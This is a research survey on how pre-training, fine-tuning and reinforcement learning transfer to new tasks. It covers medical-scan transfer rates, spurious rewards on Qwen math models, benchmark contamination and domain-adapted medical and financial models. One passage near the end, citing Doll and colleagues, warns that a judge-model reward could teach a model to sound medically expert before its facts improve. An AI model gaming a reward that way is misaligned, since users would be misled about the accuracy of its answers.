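*Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (Lee, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimated an exchange rate between each pair of six kinds of medical scan, using models that learned to reconstruct hidden parts of a scan. A rate of 0.25 from one kind to another means that training on four scans of the first kind helps a model with the second kind as much as one scan of the second kind does. Rates between abdominal CT and abdominal MRI, which show the same organs, were around one half. Head-and-neck PET scans, which show metabolic activity, had rates of only 0.03 to 0.06 with scans of the abdomen and brain.

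Transfer can also depend on direction. A T2 brain MRI scan was worth 0.49 of an abdominal CT scan, but an abdominal CT scan was worth only 0.35 of a T2 brain scan. The divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can't represent this difference because it is the same in both directions. Lee and colleagues' figures imply equal rates in both directions for nine of the 15 pairs, although they describe transfer as strongly asymmetric. In this study, closeness mattered far more than direction. Still, a rate measured in one direction may not hold in the other, and Hernandez and colleagues measured only English to Python.

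Pre-training on poorly chosen data could be worse than not pre-training at all. On a task of classifying brain PET scans, a model trained from scratch was right 75.4% of the time. Pre-training on the six kinds of scan in proportion to their availability lowered this to 69.7%, while pre-training on a mix based on the exchange rates gave 78.1%. That mix devoted more than half the budget to PET because few other kinds of scan could replace it.

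Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in particle physics in *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*. Their models classified jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The researchers kept the amount of pre-training fixed, changed only the mix of simulated jets, and calculated how best to divide increasing amounts of compute between a larger model and more fine-tuning data. For models trained from scratch, the best use of ten times as much compute included about three times as much data. Pre-training on a narrow class of jets lowered the loss but left this figure almost unchanged. Pre-training on a wider mix, which also resembled the target jets more closely, raised it to about six times, with a correspondingly smaller increase in model size.

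The experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of resemblance. Its fine-tuning also used as many as 77 million labelled jets, so it provides little evidence about learning from a few examples. But it suggests that after well-matched pre-training, additional examples can be a better use of resources than a larger model.

### Pre-training for too long

Longer pre-training can improve a base model while making it harder to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OLMo-1B, an open-weight model with about a billion parameters. The base model improved steadily as pre-training increased from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following them than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. It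 matched a version pre-trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

To find out why, the researchers pre-trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and then added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. So did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. At some point the extra damage outweighs the gains from the extra pre-training. Unlike ossified models, which adapt too little, these models lose too much when they adapt.

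A lower learning rate reduces the damage, but the model can then learn too little of the new task. Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of six target tasks. Very long pre-training still hurt performance on the target task in two cases and prediction of general web text in four.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) confirmed that fine-tuning with smaller steps preserves more of a model's general abilities. They tested four models with about a billion parameters each, comparing versions that had learned the fine-tuning data equally well. The paper traces over-training to the common practice of lowering the learning rate late in pre-training, which leaves the model in a "sharper" position, where a small change to the parameters changes the loss a lot. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive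 proof that language models follow the training dynamics behind this explanation.

The problem may be confined to small models with very long pre-training. Springer and colleagues did not find it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is roughly 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have been trained long enough for the problem to appear. A company fine-tuning a small open-weight model has reason to try a low learning rate and to check which abilities the model has lost.

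### Lower loss and useful work

Most of these laws predict loss, and a lower loss does not always make a model more useful. Loss is an average over every token, while a business may care about only a few of them. Suppose an invoice record has 200 tokens, four of which spell the account code. If the average loss per token falls from 1.0 to 0.9 on the other 196 tokens but rises from 0.05 to 0.5 on the code, the overall average falls by 9%, while the probability that the model assigns to the correct code drops from 82% to 14%.

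Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task performance follows pre-training loss. Of 46 language tasks from an earlier study, 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or had no trend. Better models can still help on some of these tasks, since a sudden jump is an improvement, but a company can't safely predict its own results from a loss curve. On one question-answering task, measuring the loss on a different kind of text reversed which of two pre-training datasets looked better.

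Loss is a better guide when the pre-training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the choice of pre-training data is the main influence on how training loss carries over to loss on other tasks. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models that share their pre-training data and reach the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if their size and design differ. A company choosing between general models usually can't use this rule, because developers train them on different and often secret data. The rule also may not hold in every field. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports settings where loss fails to predict results.

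Loss measures how well a model predicts existing documents, which is evidence about the information the model holds but not about goal mismatch. The transfer law and the transfer gap both come from models trained only to predict text, so they don't show whether a general model uses that information for the customer's goal.

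## Bringing out existing ability versus teaching new facts

Fifty coded invoices can improve a model by getting it to use an ability it already has, such as sorting purchases, in the form the company wants, or by teaching it a fact it lacks, such as that the gardener is vendor V-2207. Both raise accuracy, so the two can't be told apart by accuracy alone. But an ability carries over to new suppliers, and a better prompt might have brought it out without the invoices, while a vendor code helps only with that vendor.

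### Training on a single example

An experiment on math problems provides striking evidence that a tiny dataset can bring out a model's existing ability. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on one problem. A program gave each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise.

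Training on a single problem raised the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost the same results (73.6% and 35.9%). Most of the other problems the researchers tried singly also raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points. The main exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer in the key and one so hard that the model almost never earned a reward.

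One of the best examples asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before any training, the model usually got every step before the final cube root right, and 58% of its 128 sampled answers were 12.7, which is correct, although the answer key had 12.8. The model could already mostly solve this problem, so training on it can't have taught it much mathematics.

Training on one example still took a lot of computation, because the model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in every training step, for up to about 2,000 steps. Wang and colleagues also first trained on all 1,209 problems to rank them. They reported scores from the point in training where the model did best on the benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all their results.

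Much of the gain came from the form of the answers. The grading program looks for a final answer inside a "boxed" formatting command, which the model used in only 60% of its MATH-500 responses before training. Many responses ended in repetition. Rewarding any answer that the program could read, right or wrong, raised the score to 65.4%. Rewarding only correct answers to the same problem raised it to 72.8%, so a reward for form alone reproduced about four-fifths of the gain.

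Putting the solved example in the prompt, without any training, also raised the MATH-500 score of the 7-billion-parameter version of the model from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning. The gap was wider for the smaller version, which scored 59.0% with the example in the prompt and 72.8% after reinforcement learning. The choice of example mattered, since four examples from the model's official test kit raised the larger version's score only to 59.2%.

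Wang and colleagues also tried changing the answer key. The score after training was 57.0% when the key gave 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes produced, and 64.4% when it gave a number that the model never produced. The wrong answer that the model sometimes produced did more harm, presumably because the model could learn to give it. Clerks who habitually choose a plausible but wrong account would supply this kind of answer key.

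### Rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included two of the same researchers, then tested rewards that carried no information. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps under different rewards. In their set-up, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
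| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with one training example | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so if it can raise the score by 21 points, a 26-point rise after training on one example is weak evidence that the example taught the model anything. It seems more likely that almost any training of this kind would have pushed this model towards something it could already do.

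Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models, including versions of Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, and got different results. Random and wrong rewards nearly always left the Llama and OLMo models about the same or worse, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Training on one example also produced consistent gains on Qwen models and few on others. In Wang and colleagues' own test, it raised a Llama model's average across six benchmarks from 17.5% to 19.0%. Training on all 1,209 problems raised the average only to 19.8%, so a shortage of examples wasn't what limited that model.

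Some of the reported gains may not have needed training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including these two, with official or standardised results for the same models. In most of the papers, the starting scores were too low. In quite a few cases, the untrained model did better than the trained one when it was tested with suitable prompts, sampling settings and answer formats.

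### Why a coin toss can help

Both groups used a training method called GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, prevents them from cancelling completely.

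If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before the limit counteracts the change. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit affects it. On average, random training therefore makes very likely tokens even more likely, which amplifies whatever tendencies the model already has.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while it reasons, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and it was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 96%. Making the model start each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because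 that model had no existing skill at reasoning with code to bring out.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pre-training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. On a benchmark released after the model, it did not reproduce the rest of any problem.

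Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, which it can't have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The model can't have memorised a company's private invoices either, so an uninformative reward should not be expected to help with them.

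*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the contamination account. It compared the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards, and traced the recall of memorised answers to a few middle layers. Scaling certain neurons in those layers strengthened or suppressed the recall. The paper found no such pattern in Llama or OLMo. Qwen also improved slightly on an uncontaminated benchmark, and it improved on the same questions whichever reward it had received, which suggests that it had learned a better answer format.

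Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems to train two saved copies of OLMo-2-7B. One was from the end of pre-training, and the other was from shortly afterwards, when the developers had switched to a curated mixture with more task-focused data. They trained each copy 16 times on each of two sets of answers, using the same answers and the same random rewards for both copies. The earlier copy gained an average of 0.6 points with one set and 2.9 with the other, while the later copy gained 4.5 and 13.7. The later copy's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

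The averages are a better guide than the best run for anyone hoping to do without labels, because picking the best run requires correct answers to test it on. Mao and colleagues' results with correct rewards are more useful in practice. Two copies that both scored 3.5% before training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, so a model's current score can be a very poor guide to how much it will gain from training.

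The cause of the random-reward gains is disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments with training data that do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This makes contamination of the training problems a less likely explanation, but the test problems could still be contaminated. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, lists clipping, contamination and general model strength as competing explanations, and leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations have much the same implication for a company, because in each case large gains from tiny datasets depend on what that particular model learned in pre-training, and a result on one model may not carry over to another.

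Contamination can also enter during adaptation. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a tool that removes benchmark problems from the data for the middle stage of the model's training. But *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that the model's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's score on those puzzles rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and the paper attributes the rise mainly to the copies.

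*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single problem, designed to combine several disciplines, improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology more than training on larger datasets did. This is consistent with the example bringing out a general skill, since one problem could not contain much physics, chemistry and biology.

### Teaching facts the model doesn't have

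Fine-tuning works differently for facts than for skills. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions, such as where a person was born. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never came up. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set.

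The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it got more of the other questions wrong, including questions it could have answered from its earlier knowledge. A plausible reason is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage but also left most of the new facts unlearned. The most useful training examples overall were facts that the model got right under some prompts but not others. This resembles the sail problem, which the model could solve, but not reliably.

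PaLM 2 is an old model, and the study tested only short factual answers. Still, the result is a reason not to use fine-tuning to teach a model a vendor list, because every code on the list is a fact the model doesn't know.

Putting the facts in the prompt avoids this problem, and it also lets the model draw more conclusions from them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, invented facts using nonsense words so that no model could already know them. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested whether it could draw conclusions that the text didn't state, such as reversals (if femps are more dangerous than glons, then glons are less dangerous than femps) and simple syllogisms.

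Overall, the model drew these conclusions more flexibly when the facts were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning handled reversals better when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge. It also improved when the researchers first had the model work out conclusions from facts in its prompt, then added those conclusions to the training data. By analogy, a model fine-tuned on invoices that map the gardening firm to V-2207 may fail when asked which firm V-2207 is, unless some training examples also map the code to the firm.

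A company with its own programming system, such as C3 AI, therefore has good reason to put the documentation in the prompt before it tries fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose other abilities.

### Knowledge that a prompt doesn't reveal

A model can fail a task under every prompt and still have learned something relevant to it. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned successive saved versions of OLMo-1B, a small open-weight model, on up to 6,000 examples per task.

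On some tasks the base model improved during pre-training, and fine-tuning then added nothing. On others, such as MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, later versions of the model did no better than earlier ones when prompted with four examples. After fine-tuning, though, later versions did score higher on MNLI than earlier ones, up to a point late in pre-training. The base model had evidently been learning something useful that the prompts didn't bring out. Such hidden progress may be rarer today, because this model was very small by current standards and larger ones respond much better to prompts.

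Fine-tuning can also change how much weight existing knowledge gets without adding any. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. In one test, the models had to pick the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference within the margin of error. In the other, they had to judge whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon, and half the correct answers were yes. The general model scored 58.8%, while the medical one scored 53.1%, little better than guessing.

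To locate the knowledge behind these answers, Keng and Sun split each model's output into the direct contributions of its internal components. The same four components contributed most to choosing the right definition in both models. Removing the top 20 reduced accuracy on that test to chance, while removing 20 at random lowered it much less. The fine-tuned model apparently kept its knowledge of jargon in the same components as the general model, but gave more weight to components that favour the answer "jargon". On the second test, there were 368 cases where the two models disagreed and the fine-tuned one was wrong. In 367 of them, it had called an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", jargon. Reducing the weight of those components recovered 3 points.

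This result comes from a single pair of models, and Keng and Sun could not separate the effect of medical fine-tuning from that of UltraMedical's particular data and methods. Their technique also misses any indirect influence one component has through another. However, the result shows how an adapted model can have the relevant knowledge and still apply it worse, because training has biased its answers in one direction.

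### A test for a user's own task

These experiments suggest how a company can find out which problem it has. It needs a few dozen test cases with trusted answers, separate from any it uses as examples. The prompt should specify the answer format, the settings should follow the developer's recommendations, and a person should check that the scoring program isn't rejecting correct answers because of their format. Otherwise, any later gain may come only from fixing a poor initial setup, as in many of the papers that Chandak and colleagues examined.

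**Sampling many answers** to each case, say 64 with some randomness, can show whether the model has the information. A model with a 2% chance of being right on each attempt will be right at least once in 64 about 73% of the time. For the gardener's vendor code, with 10,000 possible codes, pure guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, so right answers that keep appearing are good evidence that the model has the information. For an account code with five plausible options, guessing would almost always succeed at least once, so the share of right answers has to be well above 20% to count as evidence.

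To test whether a model fails because it lacks information, a user can add the coding manual or the relevant past invoices to the prompt and run the cases again. A separate run with an irrelevant document of similar length serves as a control. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score considerably, so some prompts help for reasons unrelated to their content. If only the relevant document helps, the problem was missing information.

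A team can fine-tune the model on about 50 examples and compare the result with putting as many of the same examples as possible in the prompt. Testing separately on suppliers that do and don't appear in the training examples helps show what the model learned. A gain on both groups suggests that training brought out a skill or taught a general rule, while a gain only on familiar suppliers suggests that the model memorised their codes. The team can also train a second copy on the same invoices with the codes shuffled among them. If that copy improves as much, the examples taught the format and little else.

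| Result | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers are common among the samples but not reliable | The ability is there | A better prompt, taking the most common answer, or reinforcement learning |
| Only the right document helps | Missing information | Retrieval, kept up to date |
| The document doesn't help but fine-tuning does, even on new suppliers | An unwritten rule, or an ability that prompts don't bring out | More varied examples |
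| Fine-tuning helps only on familiar suppliers | Memorised facts | A lookup table or retrieval |
| Nothing helps | The examples don't contain the rule, or the task is too hard for the model | Better records or a stronger model |

A task can have more than one of these problems, so it is best to score each case individually as well as calculate a total. The steps can also give misleading results. Sampling can miss an ability that only fine-tuning reveals, as with MNLI, and a document can fail to help because it doesn't contain the rule. Distinguishing a goal mismatch from an ordinary mistake still requires a test that varies the incentive.

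## Domain-trained language models against their general base models

Sometimes a general model lacks knowledge of a whole field, not just of one company's codes. Developers often respond by continuing pre-training on the field's papers, manuals and records, and usually report that the resulting model beats general ones. The fair test of that claim compares the adapted model with its own base model, using a suitable prompt for each.

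### Medical models and their base models

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compares ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with their general base models. Most of the language models started from a version of Meta's Llama, and most of the extra training text came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers. Some test questions covered exam-style medical knowledge, and others were about real clinical notes, such as whether a patient had diabetes or what an abbreviation stood for.

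The researchers chose a prompt for each model separately. For prompts with three solved examples, they tried up to 11 formats with 10 sets of examples and kept the combination that worked best on a separate set of questions. To allow for chance, they drew 10,000 random samples from the test questions, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference in accuracy between the medical model and its base model on each sample. The medical model won if the middle 95% of these differences lay above zero, lost if it lay below zero, and otherwise tied.

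| Language models' test | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

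The two vision-language models mostly tied with their base models. The medical language models did worst on clinical notes with three examples, where they won eight comparisons with their base models, tied five and lost 17. This result is based on only 30 comparisons (ten models on three datasets), because the notes in the other datasets were too long to leave room for examples.

Some of the losses occurred because the models had to write out an answer that matched the right one exactly. When the researchers let them choose only among the answer letters, losses on clinical notes with three examples fell from 56.7% to 43.3%, and losses on medical knowledge without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost on every clinical-note dataset without examples, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. It won on half of them when choosing among letters, so it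 evidently had useful information that was missing from its free answers.

Without examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel beat its base model, Llama-2-70B, on 87.5% of the clinical-note datasets, and Med42-v1 beat the same base model on 75%. Part of their advantage may also come simply from giving usable answers, because their extra training data included conversations, while Llama-2-70B had no training in answering questions. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel won on none of the three remaining datasets, though Med42-v1 still won on two.

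The medical models did best against their general base models after fine-tuning, when the researchers used LoRA to train both models in each pair on the same questions. The medical models then never lost on medical knowledge, but their average gain was only 1.6 percentage points, and the training sets held between 10,000 and 211,000 questions. On clinical notes the models nearly always tied, even though some of those training sets had only 300 to 500 examples, where earlier training on medical text should help most.

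A likely reason for the small gains is that the base models had already been trained on much of the same material, since public pre-training datasets often include PubMed. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and broken grammar and look little like published papers. The extra training may have repeated medical content from the original training without preparing the models for clinical notes.

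Jeong and colleagues tested only questions with fixed answers, so medical training might still help with open-ended work such as writing discharge instructions. Their base models date from 2023 and 2024. Medical training would probably help newer models even less on these tests, because after fine-tuning, the medical models built on Llama 3 generally beat their base models less often than those built on Llama 2 did.

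### How a shared prompt can produce a winner

The developers of these 12 medical models had mostly reported success. Jeong and colleagues examined the nine papers that reported it. Three didn't compare the medical model with its base model. Only two accounted for the effect of the prompt, and only partly. None tested for statistical significance. In one paper, the developers fine-tuned their model, Meditron-70B, on a set of medical exam questions and compared it with a version of Clinical Camel that had only been prompted.

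To test how much the choice of prompt matters, the researchers picked the best prompt for each medical model and gave the same one to its base model. With three solved examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel's win rate on medical knowledge rose from 0% to 54.5%, and its loss rate fell from 36.4% to 0%. Yet the prompts that worked best for the two models could be almost identical. On one set of questions, apart from the solved examples, they differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer". A developer who refines a prompt while building a medical model, then uses it to test both models, can easily give the medical model an advantage unrelated to medicine.

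Small tests add to the problem. Some of the image tests had 25 questions, so a single answer moved the score by 4 points. Counting every difference in score as a win or a loss, however small, raised the win rate of LLaVA-Med, a vision-language model, from 12.5% to 62.5%. Combining both faults raised the language models' overall win rate on medical knowledge, using prompts without examples, from 9.0% to 74.2%, with no change to the models or the questions.

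### BloombergGPT and Medprompt

A model trained from scratch has no base model, so its developers must compare it with other models, and the result may depend mainly on which ones they choose. The best-known case is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg described in 2023. Bloomberg trained it on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. It beat the open general models of the time, including some larger ones, on most financial tests. But Bloomberg didn't train a matching model on general text alone, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the financial text.

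*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) then evaluated OpenAI's general models on several of the same tests. GPT-4 got about 76% right on conversational questions about figures in financial reports, while Bloomberg had reported 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT remained slightly better at picking out the names of people, organisations and places. The result shows how quickly a stronger general model can erase a domain model's lead, but not that the financial text was useless, because OpenAI had almost certainly spent far more on training GPT-4.

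Research in medicine had a similar result. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4 on medical exam questions using a prompting method called Medprompt. For each question, a program retrieved similar solved questions and added them to the prompt, along with explanations GPT-4 had written earlier. GPT-4 then answered several times with the options in different orders, and its most common answer was used as the final one. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt raised GPT-4's score from about 82% with a simple prompt to 90.2%. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%.

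GPT-4 therefore already had much of the knowledge, and better prompting brought it out. But the method needed about 10,000 solved questions, which few companies have for their own tasks. Because GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 had different base models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of medical training. Both cases are now dated because today's general models are far stronger than GPT-4.

### German medical text

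The best evidence for domain training comes from a setting where the base models had probably seen less text from the domain. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) picked out 7.3 million medical documents from a German web dataset of 428 million and continued pre-training three general models on them. This weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. To restore it, the researchers merged each adapted model with its original by interpolating between their parameters. The table shows average accuracy (%) on four sets of German medical questions, with one example in the prompt.

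| Model | Original | After continued pre-training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

Continued pre-training added 6.6 points to the weakest model and 1.6 points, a gain within the margin of error, to the strongest. These results suggest that the benefit shrinks as models grow, although a strong model also has fewer mistakes left to correct. After merging, the three models made 13%, 15% and 11% fewer mistakes than their originals, so the benefit shrinks much less by this measure. Three models are also too few to separate the effect of size from that of better original training.

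As a control, Doll and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the same amount of ordinary German web text, less than 1% of it medical. Its average score rose from 59.1% to 61.7%, compared with 64.9% for the copy trained on medical text. Nearly half of the medical copy's gain therefore came from further training on German text of any kind, and about 3 points came from the medical content. On the German version of MedQA, the ordinary text worked as well as the medical text.

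The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mini, a general model from OpenAI, judge pairs of open-ended answers to medical questions. The merged version of Qwen2.5-7B beat its original 66% of the time, and its win rate against the original 24-billion-parameter model rose from 9% to 31%. The merged 24-billion-parameter model lost to its original, despite scoring higher on the exams. After adaptation and merging, Mistral-7B switched languages unexpectedly in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 before, a fault that a company looking only at the exam scores would have missed.

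*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tracked eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters as they trained on the German medical text. Gains did not consistently shrink with size. On multiple-choice questions, the largest relative gains went to the 7-billion-parameter model in one generation of Qwen and to the 0.6-billion-parameter model in the other. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, ended slightly below its starting point. The paper also cites Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2025), who found that models specialised in Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text beat general ones at every size, and that the compute advantage grew with size.

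In the follow-up, style tended to improve before knowledge. A judge model's preference for the adapted models' answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens of training, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Ratings for clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early, while those for factual accuracy kept rising. The difference in speed is uncertain because it narrowly missed statistical significance and only six models allowed a direct comparison.

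If the pattern holds, a briefly trained model can sound like a doctor before it knows much more medicine. Doll and colleagues warn that if such a judge supplied the rewards in reinforcement learning, it would reward a model for adopting a medical tone well before its facts improved. This is one way domain training could create a goal mismatch, since the model would learn to sound expert when the user wants correct answers.

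### Baichuan's case for training from scratch

The Chinese company Baichuan decided that continued pre-training was not enough, so it trained a model from scratch. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes this 14-billion-parameter model, which the company trained on 20 trillion tokens, increasing the share of medical text in later stages. The company also collected more than a trillion tokens from over 200 authoritative medical sources.

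The paper gives two reasons for training from scratch. In preliminary experiments, Baichuan found it hard to improve a well-trained base model's medical ability without sacrificing general ability. This was especially true of models that had gone through annealing, a final phase of pre-training with a falling learning rate. The paper also argues that medical language and knowledge differ so much from general text that adding medical data or adjusting the learning rate may not work.

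The first reason is consistent with the finding by Rofin and colleagues that lowering the learning rate late in pre-training makes a model easier to damage. But Baichuan gives no figures for its experiments, and the April German study is contrary evidence, because its adapted models beat their originals on general tests as well as medical ones.

Baichuan's finished model averaged 72.2% on a range of medical tests. Qwen2.5-14B, a general model of the same size, averaged 65.4%, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B averaged 70.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 75.0%. Baichuan's model is strong for its size, but these results don't show that training from scratch was the reason, because it also differs from Qwen2.5-14B in design, general training data and later fine-tuning. The two models differed most on medical calculations (56.0% against 31.4%), where training in reasoning may matter as much as medical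 knowledge. To test its argument, Baichuan would have needed to adapt a general model using the same medical data and a similar budget.

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports that the company built its next model by giving an existing base model a light round of medical training, then fine-tuning it on examples and with reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model was trained through consultations with simulated patients, which were scored on criteria written by another model. The earlier paper had argued that general models fine-tuned on medical data often lack depth of medical knowledge, but Baichuan evidently no longer thought it necessary to start from scratch.

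### Rare attacks and the coders' habits

In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) compared two small models at sorting reports of terrorist attacks into nine types. ConfliBERT was pre-trained on text about armed conflict, while ModernBERT is a newer general model trained on 2 trillion tokens of varied text. Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT on 170,623 incidents from before 2017, tested it on later ones, and took ConfliBERT's results from published work. ConfliBERT classified 79.3% of the incidents correctly and ModernBERT 75.5%.

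The gap was widest for rare types of attack.

| Type of attack | Training examples | ConfliBERT (F1) | ModernBERT (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 83,710 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Assassination | 18,575 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Attack on a facility | 11,111 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Kidnapping | 10,789 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Hijacking | 613 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Meher concludes that domain pre-training partly makes up for a shortage of labelled examples. But the number of examples can't fully explain the difference, because ConfliBERT did much better than the other model on assassinations and no better on kidnappings, which had fewer examples. Assassinations are easy to confuse with other armed assaults, and pre-training on conflict text may help a model tell them apart. The two models also differ in design and training details, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from the conflict text.

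Meher also tried six large general models without fine-tuning or examples. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, classified 65.9% of a 2,000-incident sample correctly. It matched the fine-tuned models on bombings, but on incidents that the database's coders had labelled "unknown" its F1 score was 0.07, compared with 0.61 for ModernBERT and 0.65 for ConfliBERT. The prompt listed the categories but didn't explain when the coders used "unknown". The fine-tuned models could learn this from labelled incidents, but Gemini wouldn't have learned it from more training on text about armed conflict.

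### Testing the gap rule

Meher proposes a general rule that the value of domain pre-training depends on the gap between what a general model has already learned and what the task requires. Several of the other results fit this rule. The Llama models gained little from extra training on biomedical papers, many of which were probably in their original training data, while the models in the German study had more to learn and gained more. The rule also explains why an advantage like BloombergGPT's may not last, since each new generation of general models narrows the gap.

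Clinical notes differ a lot from the public text that models usually learn from, so medical training should have helped a great deal, but it rarely did. The rule holds only if the training text contains what the model is missing. Biomedical papers don't teach a model to read a hurried doctor's notes, just as accounting textbooks don't contain the gardener's vendor code.

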